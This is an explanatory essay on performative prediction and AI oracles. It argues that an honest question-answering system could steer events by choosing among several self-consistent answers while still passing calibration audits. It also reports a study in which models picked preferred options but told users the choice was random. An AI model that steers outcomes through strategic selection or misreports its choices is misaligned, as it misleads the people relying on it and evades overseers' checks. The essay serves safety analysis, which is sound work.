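# Whether an honest question-answering AI can still steer the world by choosing among equally valid answers

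## Honest answers that change what they describe

A forecast about people can change the thing it forecasts, because people read forecasts and act on them. Sociologists speak of self-fulfilling and self-defeating prophecies, and computer scientists call the effect *performativity*. It matters for AI safety because one long-standing proposal for a safe AI is a machine that only answers questions, and such a machine still affects the world through what people do in response to its answers.

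Some of the clearest examples come from financial markets. Joseph Granville published a stock-market letter that thousands of American investors relied on. One morning in early January 1981, he advised them in the letter to "buy aggressively". At half past six that evening, thirty workers in a Florida office began telephoning subscribers around the world with the opposite advice, to sell everything, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Bull Market by the Horns*. The Dow Jones index fell 2.4 percent on what was then record volume, according to the anniversary column *Abandon all hope* (2016). How much the calls contributed to the fall is a guess, but a trusted warning of lower prices gives shareholders a reason to sell, and their selling lowers prices.

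Suppose an AI system in Granville's place knows far more than he did, never states what it believes to be false, and can predict how its readers will respond. If a forecast of a rise and a forecast of a fall would each come true once published, the system can honestly give either one, and its choice decides what happens. Whether honesty leaves an AI room to steer the world depends largely on the difference between influence and steering. *Influence* is any effect an answer has on events, wanted or not, and every useful answer has some. *Steering* is influence that comes from choosing answers because of the outcomes they bring about.

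### Machines that only answer

In this literature, an *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the idea in their 2012 paper *Thinking inside the box*. They saw no strong reason to expect AI to stop at the human level, and they thought a system well beyond that level would have great power to direct the future according to its goals, which might be flawed. Solving that problem in general had proved harder than expected. An oracle avoids part of it because it cannot trade, send messages or run machinery, and can affect the world only through people who read its answers and decide what to do. They did not think this restriction was enough, and much of their paper critiques ways to control even this limited kind of AI.

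Later versions of the proposal rest on the hope that a system which only reports its beliefs will not develop a drive to reshape the world. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, accepts this hope but notes that once somebody acts on an oracle's output, that output is among the causes of the events it describes. Preventing this influence would defeat the oracle's purpose, since people consult it so that what they learn can affect what they do. Heitzig worries instead about the system's discretion over which answer to give.

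### Three standards of honesty

An honest answer states what the system believes will happen once it has given that answer. Suppose a pollster privately puts a candidate's chances at 90 percent, but knows that publishing the figure will keep some of the candidate's supporters at home. Publishing 90 percent would not be honest, because that is the pollster's estimate of the candidate's chances if the figure stays private. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) adopt this standard in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* because a reader can draw no useful conclusion from a reported probability that may be far from the probability that holds after the report. They also assume that an AI system has explicit beliefs, since otherwise there would be nothing to compare its reports with.

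People often mean something else by honesty, and three standards in particular are easy to run together.

Literal truth is the most familiar standard of honesty, and a statement meets it if things are as the statement describes them. It is a weak constraint on influence. In February 2026 the firm Citrini Research published a scenario, written as if from 2028, about an economic crisis brought on by AI. The firm stated plainly that it was not a prediction. DePorre (2026), in *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down*, named it as the main reason for a day of heavy selling, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, described it as speculative financial fiction that had gripped Wall Street. Commentators tend to blame a bad day in the markets on a single cause too quickly, but if they were even partly right here, investors moved prices in response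 to a text that made no forecast and so could not have made a false one. Literal truth is also hard to apply to probabilities, since neither rain nor sunshine tomorrow can show that a forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain was untrue.

The usual standard for probabilities is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability it announces. Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, and a forecaster can achieve it while holding back nearly everything it knows. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, even though on some mornings a storm is already visible. Statisticians therefore use a stricter version, *multicalibration*, which requires calibration within many subgroups of cases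 as well as overall.

The third standard concerns how the system arrives at its answer. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a design called Scientist AI and use "honest" to mean "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". The system's data, its prior assumptions and the class of models it can represent determine its outputs, which are "entirely unaffected by a utility function of downstream effects of the answer". A system with poor data may give a badly wrong answer and still be non-strategic, as long as no preference about the consequences shaped the error. The system may also predict consequences, including those of its own answers, but it may not choose answers for the sake of those consequences.

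A forecaster can satisfy Oesterheld and colleagues' definition and still fail this third test. If several reports would each match its beliefs exactly, it can pick the one whose results it prefers. They acknowledge this gap and say that ideally an oracle would not think about how to influence the world at all. Using "honest" only for the match between report and belief, and treating "non-strategic" as a further requirement, helps avoid confusion.

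The further demand is also much harder to check. An auditor can test calibration by comparing forecasts with outcomes, but can learn little about motive that way. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that when a predictor shapes events and is also multicalibrated, outcomes behave as if they were drawn from the predictor's own forecasts. Somebody who saw only the data might conclude that the predictor had no influence and was simply very good at predicting.

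### The reaction function

If an oracle announces a probability p for a yes-or-no event, the *reaction function* g(p) gives the probability of the event after that announcement. It depends on how many readers believe the forecast, how they act on it, and how their actions affect the event. The function is constant for the return of Halley's comet, because no announcement alters the comet's orbit, but it varies with p for a bank failure or an election.

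An announced probability survives its own announcement if the event, once people have reacted, has just the probability announced. In symbols:

g(p) = p

An answer with this property is *self-consistent*. It is a fixed point of g, meaning that applying g leaves it unchanged. If the system's beliefs about g are correct, its honest answers are exactly the self-consistent ones.

Two formulas from *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) show how the condition works. Both start from a baseline b, the probability the event would have if no forecast were made.

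The self-fulfilling formula models a drift towards the forecast:

g(p) = αp + (1 − α)b

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly announcing a forecast moves the true chance of the event towards the forecast. Inflation is the standard example, because firms and workers who expect higher prices ask for higher prices and wages. Suppose the baseline chance of high inflation, b, is 20 percent and α is one half. Announcing 60 percent then raises the true chance, g(p), to 40 percent, so the forecast partly fulfils itself but is still wrong. Solving g(p) = p gives p = b whenever α is below 1, so the only self-consistent answer is the original 20 percent. At α = 1, the true chance becomes whatever number is announced.

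The self-defeating formula models an election in which confident forecasts breed complacency. The closer the announcement is to 0 or 1, the more it pushes the race back towards even odds:

g(p) = 0.5s + (1 − s)b, where s = 4(p − 0.5)²

Suppose the leading candidate would win with probability 90 percent if nobody published a forecast. Publishing 90 percent makes s equal to 0.64 and lowers the candidate's chances to about 64 percent, so the forecast is wrong once it is published. With b = 0.9, the equation g(p) = p has one solution between 0 and 1, at roughly 0.78, so there is one correct forecast. If the pollster announces 78 percent, some supporters stay at home and the candidate's chances settle at 78 percent. The honest answer is therefore 78 percent, although the pollster believed 90 percent before deciding to publish.

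### From Morgenstern to Simon

The election example answers, on a small scale, an argument that troubled economists for a generation. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) summarise his reasoning in *Performative Prediction*, a forecast published with authority causes economic activity that changes the outcome and so invalidates the forecast. Morgenstern thought this difficulty was fundamental to social events and unique to them.

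Twenty years later, the sociologist Robert Merton named the opposite case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He defined it as a belief that is false at the outset but provokes the behaviour that makes it true. In his parable, the Last National Bank is sound in 1932 until its depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and the bank is insolvent by the end of the next day. In a footnote, he named the counterpart, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that makes the prophecy fail. Merton also observed that self-fulfilling errors last because the prophet can cite the actual course of events as proof of having been right from the start.

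Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds to the definition that at least some of the people involved must misunderstand the process, thinking that their belief reflects a reality it in fact created. Merton's depositors, for example, do not see that they are ruining the bank. By contrast, an oracle that models the effects of its own answers does not make this mistake, even if its readers do, and its forecast need not be false at any stage.

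Two papers published in 1954 challenged the claim that a public prediction cannot be correct when people react to it. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because nobody hears them. They studied a market in which a published price forecast affects suppliers' expectations, and through them the price. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which may attract voters to the leader or rally them to the underdog. Both papers found that a public prediction can be correct despite these reactions if the outcome is bounded and the reaction function is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never produces a sudden jump in the result.

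For a single probability, the proof is short. The gap g(p) − p is the amount by which the resulting probability exceeds the announced one. At p = 0 the gap cannot be negative, because no probability is below 0. At p = 1 it cannot be positive, because no probability is above 1. If g is continuous, the gap is too, so it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and there g(p) = p. Brouwer's fixed point theorem proves the same result for several quantities at once.

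A forecast can be correct even though it changes the outcome it predicts, because a forecaster who knows how the outcome will change can allow for that. Morgenstern recognized the effect but wrongly inferred that it must make the forecast false. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, restated the point for self-defeating predictions, which seem harder to get right, arguing that in most cases at least one correct public prediction exists in principle.

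Knowing that a correct prediction exists in principle may not help a human forecaster much. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, observes that to find the correct prediction in Grunberg and Modigliani's model, a forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast, and that each degree of belief yields a different correct answer. The paper also finds that this knowledge hardly matters when everyone does what they expect others to do, as in a bank run. A forecaster whom people fully believe can then make a correct public prediction, even if no correct private one was available, because their belief is enough to make it come true.

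The guarantee also has limits. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that in a general model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even for otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Continuity can also fail. If an event is certain after any forecast below one half and impossible after any other, no single number is a self-consistent forecast.

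Perdomo's result gets around both the missing knowledge and the jumps by letting the forecaster randomise and learn from repeated cases. In the example just given, a forecaster who announces 49 percent half the time and 51 percent the other half sees the event occur half the time, so the average forecast matches the average outcome. The forecaster therefore passes any test too coarse to distinguish 49 percent from 51. Perdomo proves that learning algorithms can efficiently find predictors that pass large collections of such tests, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of cases observed. The proof does not assume that people's reactions are smooth. However, a predictor that passes may explain none of the variation in outcomes, so passing does not show that its forecasts are good.

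The 1954 argument was meant to refute a claim of impossibility, so a single correct prediction was enough. It shows that the gap between g(p) and p reaches zero at least once, but it doesn't limit how often this happens or give a rule for which answer to announce when there are several. Heitzig sees this choice as the difficulty for oracles, because the condition g(p) = p usually has more than one solution and "choosing among them is an act".

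## When several predictions are all honest

The number of self-consistent answers to a question depends on the shape of its reaction function. This function can be drawn on a square graph with the announced probability on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. The two probabilities are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The reaction function is a curve from the left edge to the right edge, and a forecast is self-consistent wherever the curve meets the diagonal.

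As the proof above showed, a curve without breaks must meet the diagonal at least once, because it cannot start below the diagonal or end above it. It can meet the diagonal more than once by dipping below it, climbing back above it and dipping again. Each meeting point is a *candidate answer*. Unless the curve touches the diagonal without crossing it or meets it at a corner, the number of candidates is odd, so a question with more than one has at least three.

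Whether the curve can climb back to the diagonal depends on its slope, which is the number of percentage points the true chance gains when the forecast rises by one point. If the slope is below 1 everywhere, a curve that has fallen below the diagonal stays below it, and the question has a single candidate. This is the case whenever higher forecasts lower the chance of the event, and also in the inflation example above, where each extra point in the forecast adds only half a point to the true chance. A smooth curve can have several candidates only if people's reactions push the slope above 1 over some part of the range. Between any two candidates the average slope is exactly 1, because the true chances differ by as much as the forecasts do.

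A curve with a break in it may miss the diagonal. Suppose a donor can give a charity up to £2 million and first asks it to predict the gift in whole pounds. If the donor always gives £1 less than the charity predicts, down to a minimum of zero, the only accurate prediction is zero, and the charity gets nothing. If the donor always gives £1 more, up to the maximum, the only accurate prediction is £2 million. The amount the donor originally planned to give makes no difference in either case. Now suppose the more generous donor thinks a prediction of £2 million is greedy and responds by giving nothing. Every smaller prediction is still £1 too low, and a prediction of £2 million is now £2 million too high, so the charity can't make a correct prediction.

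On the graph, this donor's curve stays just above the diagonal and then drops from the top edge to the bottom, skipping past the diagonal without touching it. Only a downward jump can skip the diagonal. An upward jump, such as a sudden bank run once forecasts of failure pass some level, still leaves at least one meeting point, because the curve has to come back down to the diagonal by the right edge. Crowds also tend to react less abruptly than a single donor, since different people change their minds at different forecasts. Having more than one correct forecast is therefore probably a more common problem than having none.

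### A startup with three honest forecasts

Heitzig gives an example in which a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money they put in and how hard everyone works. The reaction function is

g(p) = p + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(αp + β), with α = −25/12 and β = −25/36

Everything after the first p is the gap between the forecast and the chance that results from it. The gap is zero at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, where one of the brackets is zero. The last bracket is zero only at a negative p, so it adds no candidate. It keeps the curve rising steadily from 0.05 at the left edge to 0.95 at the right.

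The oracle can thus honestly announce 10, 80 or 90 percent, since whichever of these it announces becomes the founder's actual chance. Nothing in her question favours one figure over another. Heitzig proposes reporting a set of values, but an oracle that must give a single number has to choose one of the three somehow.

The oracle can find a candidate by trial and correction. It takes a trial answer, works out what chance would result if it announced that answer, uses the result as its next trial, and repeats. In the startup example, starting at 40 percent leads to 31, then 23, 17, 14 and 12, and the sequence settles at 10. Starting at 82 percent, the sequence rises slowly and settles at 90.

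A candidate is *stable* if trial answers close to it move towards it under this procedure, and *unstable* if they move away. Near a candidate, each round multiplies the remaining error by roughly the slope of the curve there. The slope is about 0.49 at the 10 percent answer, so each round roughly halves the error. At 90 percent it is about 0.79, so the error shrinks by about a fifth. At 80 percent it is about 1.17, so the error grows by about a sixth. The *basin* of a stable candidate is the set of trial answers that lead the procedure to it. In this example, every trial answer below 80 percent is in the basin of 10 percent, and every one above 80 percent is in the basin of 90 percent.

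When the slope is negative, the error changes sign each round. In the election example, where the one correct forecast is about 78 percent, a pollster who started from 90 would get 64, then 87, then 68, and would gradually close in on 78. If the slope there were steeper than −1, trial answers near 78 would swing further away each round. So even when a question has exactly one correct forecast, this method may never find it.

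A prediction's stability doesn't affect its honesty. If the oracle has modelled the founder correctly and announces 80 percent, her chance is 80 percent. But an oracle that searches by trial and correction will almost never arrive at 80. It will reach 10 or 90, depending on where it starts. Heitzig puts the founder's chance at 40 percent if the oracle declines to answer. A search that starts from that figure ends at 10 percent, and one that starts from an optimistic guess of 85 ends at 90. The starting point then acts as a *tie-break rule*, meaning whatever determines which candidate a system gives, whether or not anyone designed it.

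The two optimistic answers also depend on small details of the curve, which never rises more than half a percentage point above the diagonal between 80 and 90 percent. If the founder's chance were half a point lower after every forecast, both answers would disappear, leaving only one near 10 percent. The pessimistic answer would disappear only if her chance were more than nine points higher after every forecast. An oracle whose model of its readers is slightly wrong may therefore miscount the honest answers.

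### When nearly right is good enough

Forecasts don't need to be exact to many decimal places, so suppose one counts as honest if it is within one percentage point of the chance that results from making it. In the startup example, every figure from about 8 to 12 percent and from about 75 to 93 percent then qualifies. These two ranges replace the three exact answers and cover more than a fifth of the scale. The upper range includes everything between 80 and 90 percent, because none of those forecasts is wrong by more than half a point.

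A short calculation gives the width of these ranges. Close to a candidate, the curve is nearly a straight line, and its slope there is written g′. A forecast at a distance d from the candidate is then wrong by about d × |1 − g′|. To keep the error within a tolerance ε, the distance can be at most ε/|1 − g′| on either side, so the width of the acceptable range is roughly

2ε / |1 − g′|

With a tolerance of one point, the range is about 4 points wide around the 10 percent answer, 12 around the 80 percent answer and 10 around the 90 percent answer. The last two ranges overlap, so they merge into one.

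The width grows without limit as the slope approaches 1, so an oracle can have a lot of choice even when only one answer is exactly right. In the inflation example, where the slope is one half, forecasts from 18 to 22 percent are within a point of the truth. If firms and workers followed forecasts more closely, so that the slope were 0.9, any forecast from 10 to 30 percent would be within a point, although only 20 percent would be exactly right. The perverse donor is the extreme case. The slope there is exactly 1 over nearly the whole range, so a charity that accepts an error of £1 can predict any sum up to £2 million.

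Requiring more precision would narrow the choice but be hard to enforce. An auditor can test a probability only against many similar cases, and would need about five thousand of them to distinguish a true rate of 85 percent from one of 86 with reasonable confidence. An auditor checking a forecast about a founder's startup would not have five thousand similar startups to compare it with. For most questions where a forecast could change a great deal, nobody could show that an answer a point or two away from a candidate was wrong.

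### Influence is common, but several candidates are harder to show

The 2016 forum post *True answers from AI* proposed a way to get honest answers from an AI system. In response, a reader described an oracle with a good record that publishes its forecasts and is asked for the chance of nuclear war between Russia and the United States within six months. The reader suggested that either 0.001 or 0.8 would probably be accurate once published. The reply was that the proposed design avoids this problem because the AI answers as if nobody will ever read its predictions.

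A forecast of war might fulfil itself, because a government that expects an attack has reason to put its forces on alert or even to strike first, and its preparations alarm the other side. But a forecast of 80 percent would also set off urgent diplomacy, and if that brought the chance down to 30 percent, 80 percent would not be an honest answer. The reader's two figures, 0.1 and 80 percent, can both be honest only if raising the forecast from the first to the second raises the chance of war by the same 79.9 points. The comment gives no reason to expect so exact a match, although the match need not be exact if some error is allowed.

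Evidence that different forecasts lead to different outcomes is enough to show influence, but showing that a question has several candidate answers also requires the outcomes to differ by as much as the forecasts do. Most of the available evidence is about influence. Heitzig's claim that the condition g(p) = p usually has more than one solution rests on theory rather than on a survey of real questions.

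Naito and Shirado (2026) illustrate the difference in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*. They recruited 1,305 people for four studies based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. In the main version, Box A contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI system has predicted that the player will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that the player will take both. The contents are fixed before players choose, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking only Box B. Players who think the AI can foresee their choice may still take only Box B, hoping it contains the $3.

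In the largest study, with 601 people, 45 percent took only Box B when they believed that an AI had made the prediction, compared with 15.3 percent when a random generator had filled the box. Chatting with a chatbot beforehand made no significant difference. In another study, 303 people considered imaginary decisions with the same structure, such as whether to turn down a job interview because another employer might have predicted that they would accept it. They gave up the sure benefit in 10.6 percent of cases without a predictor, 26.7 percent with an AI predictor and 36.6 percent with a human expert.

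None of the AI systems in these studies predicted anything, and players chose before they learned what the supposed prediction was. The effect came from their belief that a prediction existed. That is good evidence of influence, but it cannot show that two different forecasts would each have come true.

The fourth study comes closer, because Naito and Shirado varied the predictions. They had 201 people play five rounds and told them the prediction after each one. The AI always predicted one box for about half of the players and both boxes for the rest. In the last round, 30.6 percent of the players predicted to take both boxes took one. The study's overall accuracy figures imply that about half of the other group did too. Opposite predictions led to behaviour that differed by only about 20 percentage points, but the difference would have had to be 100 points for both predictions to be correct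 for every player.

Accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent over the five rounds, although the predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy and warn that observers might think such an AI was becoming more skilled. At least part of the rise has a simpler explanation. When the AI always predicted two boxes, Box B was always empty, so players who took it alone earned nothing and had good reason to switch to taking both, whatever they thought of the AI.

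### Predictions about patients in a coma

Medical predictions can have much stronger effects, because doctors sometimes end treatment when they expect a patient to die. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* gives the example of Hans, a 62-year-old man in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Tests suggest severe brain damage, his doctors and family agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. Their decision may well be reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that self-fulfilling predictions in general produce no error signal, because the outcome agrees with them.

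A forecast that a patient has no chance of recovery is self-consistent if it leads the doctors to end treatment. Suppose the same patient would have a 5 percent chance with continued treatment, and a forecast of 5 percent would persuade the doctors and family to continue. Then 0 and 5 percent are both honest answers. The two numbers are close, but the patient can survive only if the forecast is 5 percent.

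Nobody can directly observe how many patients are in this position, so Elmer, Coppler and colleagues asked specialists to estimate it in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (2025). They reviewed 2,391 people who were comatose after a cardiac arrest and came to a single medical centre between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support, or died of organ failure or another arrest. Small panels drawn from 38 international experts studied each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

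At least one expert put that chance at 1 percent or more in 63.8 percent of the cases. All the experts on the panel did so in 15.9 percent of cases, and they all put it at 10 percent or more in only 18 cases. If the experts are right, a second candidate exists for a sizeable minority of the patients, but it is usually a low number. These estimates are opinions about events that never happened. The experts knew which patients had died, and much of their experience comes from hospitals where doctors withdraw treatment from people with a poor prognosis.

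Following patients whose treatment continues gives firmer evidence. *Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose*, a paper about bleeding in the brain, describes an earlier study in which doctors avoided do-not-resuscitate orders for the first five days in severe cases. Far fewer patients died than a standard severity score predicted, and after 90 days nearly a third had no more than moderate disability. The study compared patients' outcomes with the score's predictions, not with the outcomes of similar patients under ordinary care, so other differences may explain part of the gap. Still, the result suggests that some grim forecasts are accurate partly because doctors act on them.

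The evidence on cardiac arrest is less worrying for patients with several bad test results. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) covers 101 people at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after the arrest. None had life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had recovered well, but none of them were among the 16 patients who had two or more bad results at their latest tests within 14 days.

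Sixteen patients are too few to settle the matter. If one in ten such patients could recover, a group of sixteen would still include no recoveries nearly one time in five. But Goetze and colleagues point out that larger studies in South Korea and Italy, where withdrawal of treatment played little or no part, also found no false alarms from pairs of bad results. For these patients, a forecast of a poor outcome seems to be right whatever the doctors do, so the reaction function is almost flat and has only one candidate.

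Earlier tests were less reliable. One patient with two bad results in the first week had none by the second week and recovered well. Doctors make most decisions to withdraw treatment between the third and tenth days, so some decide before the more reliable results are available. Patients are most likely to have two honest prognoses when their doctors must decide early or their test results are mixed.

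### Two forecasts that both came true

Laboratory bank runs provide the most direct evidence that several predictions can all be honest. Arifovic and Jiang (2014), in *Do Sunspots Matter?*, had groups of ten people play depositors for fifty rounds. In each round, every player decided whether to withdraw their money or wait. Waiting paid more only if enough others waited too. Before the players chose, their screens showed a forecast that either at least or at most a certain number of them would withdraw. At that number, withdrawing and waiting paid the same.

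Arifovic and Jiang generated the forecasts at random and told the players so. They also ran six practice rounds with preset results that matched the forecasts, which gave the players some reason to expect others to follow the forecasts. Six groups played each of three versions of the game, which differed in the share of depositors who had to wait for waiting to pay more than withdrawing.

| Share who had to wait | Average withdrawals after a low forecast | Average withdrawals after a high forecast |
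|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.21 of 10 | 0.26 of 10 |
| 70 percent (the four groups that kept following the forecasts) | 0.36 to 2.14 of 10 | 7.79 to 8.54 of 10 |
| 90 percent | 8.09 of 10 | 8.78 of 10 |

In the 70 percent version, four of the six groups switched back and forth with the forecasts throughout the game. The break-even number was three withdrawals, so forecasts of three or fewer and forecasts of three or more both tended to come true. The other two groups followed the forecasts for 20 to 26 rounds and then settled into permanent runs. In the other two versions, people largely ignored the forecasts, and only one of the two forecasts regularly came true. Economic theory allows both outcomes in all three versions, but forecasts could determine which one occurred only when players were unsure what the others would do.

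In a larger experiment, *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment*, Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2020) found that even this version of the game does not reliably produce the effect. They linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia and recruited 1,246 people, who played in groups of ten or about eighty. In the 70 percent version, all eight large groups ended in a run, regardless of the forecasts. One of them followed the forecasts until the thirty-ninth round, when too few people trusted a forecast of low withdrawals. Of the twelve small groups, five ended in a run, five ended with everyone or nearly everyone waiting, and only two were still following the forecasts at the end. In six of the small groups, forecasts tended to persist from round to round as they had in the 2014 experiment, but none of these groups kept following them.

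Arifovic and colleagues note that both outcomes are locally stable in theory, and that none of the standard theories they considered predicts a difference between groups of ten and eighty players. A reaction function based only on payoffs may therefore show two possible predictions when a real crowd would make only one come true. But a forecast that everyone knows is random is a weak test of what a trusted oracle could do, since players in the large groups had little reason to think that eighty strangers would believe it.

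### Trust makes the curve steeper

People now have better reasons to act on a forecast from an AI system. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance and down from about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. The organisation that runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that also compares AI models with elite human forecasters, reached a similar conclusion in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

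As King and Mertens observe, a prediction can fulfil itself only if somebody treats it as credible. Readers who ignore a forecast make the reaction function flatter, and a flatter curve is less likely to cross the diagonal more than once. In the startup example, suppose Heitzig's curve describes what happens when everyone believes the oracle. If people with 2 percent of the influence over the outcome instead ignore it and act as they would have without an answer, the curve lies below the diagonal everywhere from 80 to 90 percent, and the two optimistic answers disappear. They return once about half of those people come to trust the oracle.

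An AI system can build that trust on questions where its forecasts don't affect the outcome, such as the weather or distant elections. Its readers may then act on its forecasts on questions where their reaction does affect the outcome, and a question that used to have one honest answer may come to have several.

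## The argument that honesty leaves room to steer

If a question has several honest answers, the oracle's choice among them affects what happens. Whether an oracle could use such choices to steer events without saying anything false depends on an argument with five premises:

1. An oracle's answers influence events.
2. Some questions have several candidate answers.
3. Honesty does not rank the candidates.
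4. Something must determine which candidate the oracle gives.
5. If whatever determines the choice tracks the outcomes, the oracle is steering.

An oracle could therefore steer the world while giving only honest answers. This conclusion is about what honesty permits, so it could be true even if no existing system behaves this way.

An oracle can influence events even by declining to answer. In Heitzig's startup example, the founder's chance of success is 40 percent if the oracle stays silent, and 10, 80 or 90 percent depending on which honest answer it gives. Allowing the oracle to refuse therefore gives it one more option to choose from. The premise fails only where nobody acts differently because of the answer or its absence.

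A more serious objection is that most questions have only one honest answer. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes mention online prediction markets on whether a particular person will find a romantic partner. A high probability makes the person look desirable and a low one suggests a hidden flaw, so either could affect who gets in touch. But as with the forecasts of nuclear war, two different forecasts could both be accurate only if the choice between them changed the person's chances by as much as the forecasts differ, and a number on a website probably doesn't have that much effect. The objection is probably right about most questions. The argument needs only some exceptions, but how far an oracle could steer depends heavily on how many there are.

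### Why honesty does not break the tie

Every candidate answer matches the system's beliefs exactly, so honesty gives it no reason to choose one over another. More knowledge would not help either, because an oracle choosing between 10 and 90 percent may already know everything about the founder and her investors. This differs from a disagreement between two doctors about a prognosis, where further tests may show which of them is right.

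Some rules for choosing an answer sound neutral because they don't refer to a preferred outcome. One is to give the candidate closest to what would have happened without an answer, and another is to start from that same figure and search by trial and correction. If the founder's chance without an answer were 60 percent instead of 40, the first rule would give the founder an 80 percent chance and the second a 10 percent chance. Honesty gives no reason to prefer either rule.

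A critic might reply that a fully honest oracle would disclose that other answers could also have come true. Disclosure would usefully tell the founder that a choice existed, but it would also change what she and her investors react to. Heitzig assumes that ambiguity unsettles the founder and pulls her chance towards 40 percent. If the oracle gives her the whole range from 10 to 90 percent, her chance becomes about 41 percent, which is not one of the three original candidates. By choosing to disclose, the oracle leaves her worse off than if it had answered 90 percent and better off than if it had answered 10 percent. If her investors insist on a single figure, the oracle must still choose one.

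### Machines are poor at tossing coins

When a question has several equally valid answers, an honest oracle that gives only one needs some way to choose it. Tossing a coin would keep the oracle's preferences out of the choice, but language models do not reliably simulate a fair coin when asked. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that several models gave nearly even results in one language but mostly one side in another.

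Much of what determines a model's choice seems accidental. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 language models to name one item from each of 95 categories, and also to pick a word. Most models answered each prompt eight times. When the category was trees, hundreds of answers would have been correct, but 95 percent were "oak". When the models could pick any word, 46 percent of the answers were "serendipity".

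Parikh also tested an open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, at successive stages of training. Before its developers trained it on example answers, it never picked "serendipity" in 199 valid answers. Afterwards it picked the word 14 percent of the time, which fell to 2 percent after later stages. There is no sign that anyone wanted the model to favour this word or that the model gained anything by it, so training can produce a tie-break rule that nobody designed.

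Other choices look more like preferences. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to rate 100 leisure activities. In separate conversations, they asked the models to pick one of two activities completely at random for a group of friends who could not agree on their weekend plans. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was 0.82, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

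Giving GPT-5.5 a clock that showed the time to a millionth of a second only reduced the correlation to 0.53. The model could have decided in advance that an even final digit meant the first activity, but it often chose its rule after seeing the time. A coin-flip tool, which leaves less to interpret, reduced the correlation to 0.14. Two Claude models from Anthropic showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting, so the failure is not inevitable. Betley and colleagues could not rule out that the models were picking what they thought best for the friends. Even so, the friends had asked for a random choice, and the models mostly told them the choice was random.

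### Influence, arbitrary selection and steering

Bengio and colleagues describe a simplified process that helps separate steering from other kinds of influence. A marker sits on a line of whole numbers and moves one place left or right each turn. Before each move, a predictor announces the chance that the marker will go right. Any announcement from 25 to 75 percent becomes the true chance, so the predictor can honestly give any answer in that range on every turn.

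The marker's path depends on how the predictor chooses among them. The table compares three rules for a marker that starts at 0.

| How the predictor chooses | Where the marker is after 10,000 turns |
|---|---|
| Tosses a fair coin between 25 and 75 percent | Usually within 200 places of 0, equally often on either side |
| Always announces 75 percent | About 5,000 places to the right |
| Announces 75 percent when the marker is left of 100, 25 percent when it is right of 100, and 50 percent at 100 | Within 3 places of 100, more than 95 percent of the time |

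The coin-tossing predictor influences every move but doesn't push the marker in any consistent direction, so the marker wanders just as it would if the predictor always announced 50 percent. The predictor that always announces 75 percent has a large effect, but its selection is arbitrary, though persistent, because it would announce the same number if the right-hand side led to disaster. Only the third predictor steers, because its answers depend on where they will send the marker. All three are perfectly calibrated, so an auditor comparing forecasts with results would find nothing wrong with any of them.

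One way to detect steering is to change which answers lead to which outcomes and see whether the answers change. Bengio and colleagues use a related idea in their mathematics. At the start, nothing distinguishes the marker's left side from its right, so if a predictor with no preference among outcomes pulls the marker towards 100, it should pull equally hard towards −100. The third predictor breaks this symmetry. But a predictor that always pulled the marker back to 0 would preserve the symmetry, so this test can miss a preference for keeping things as they are.

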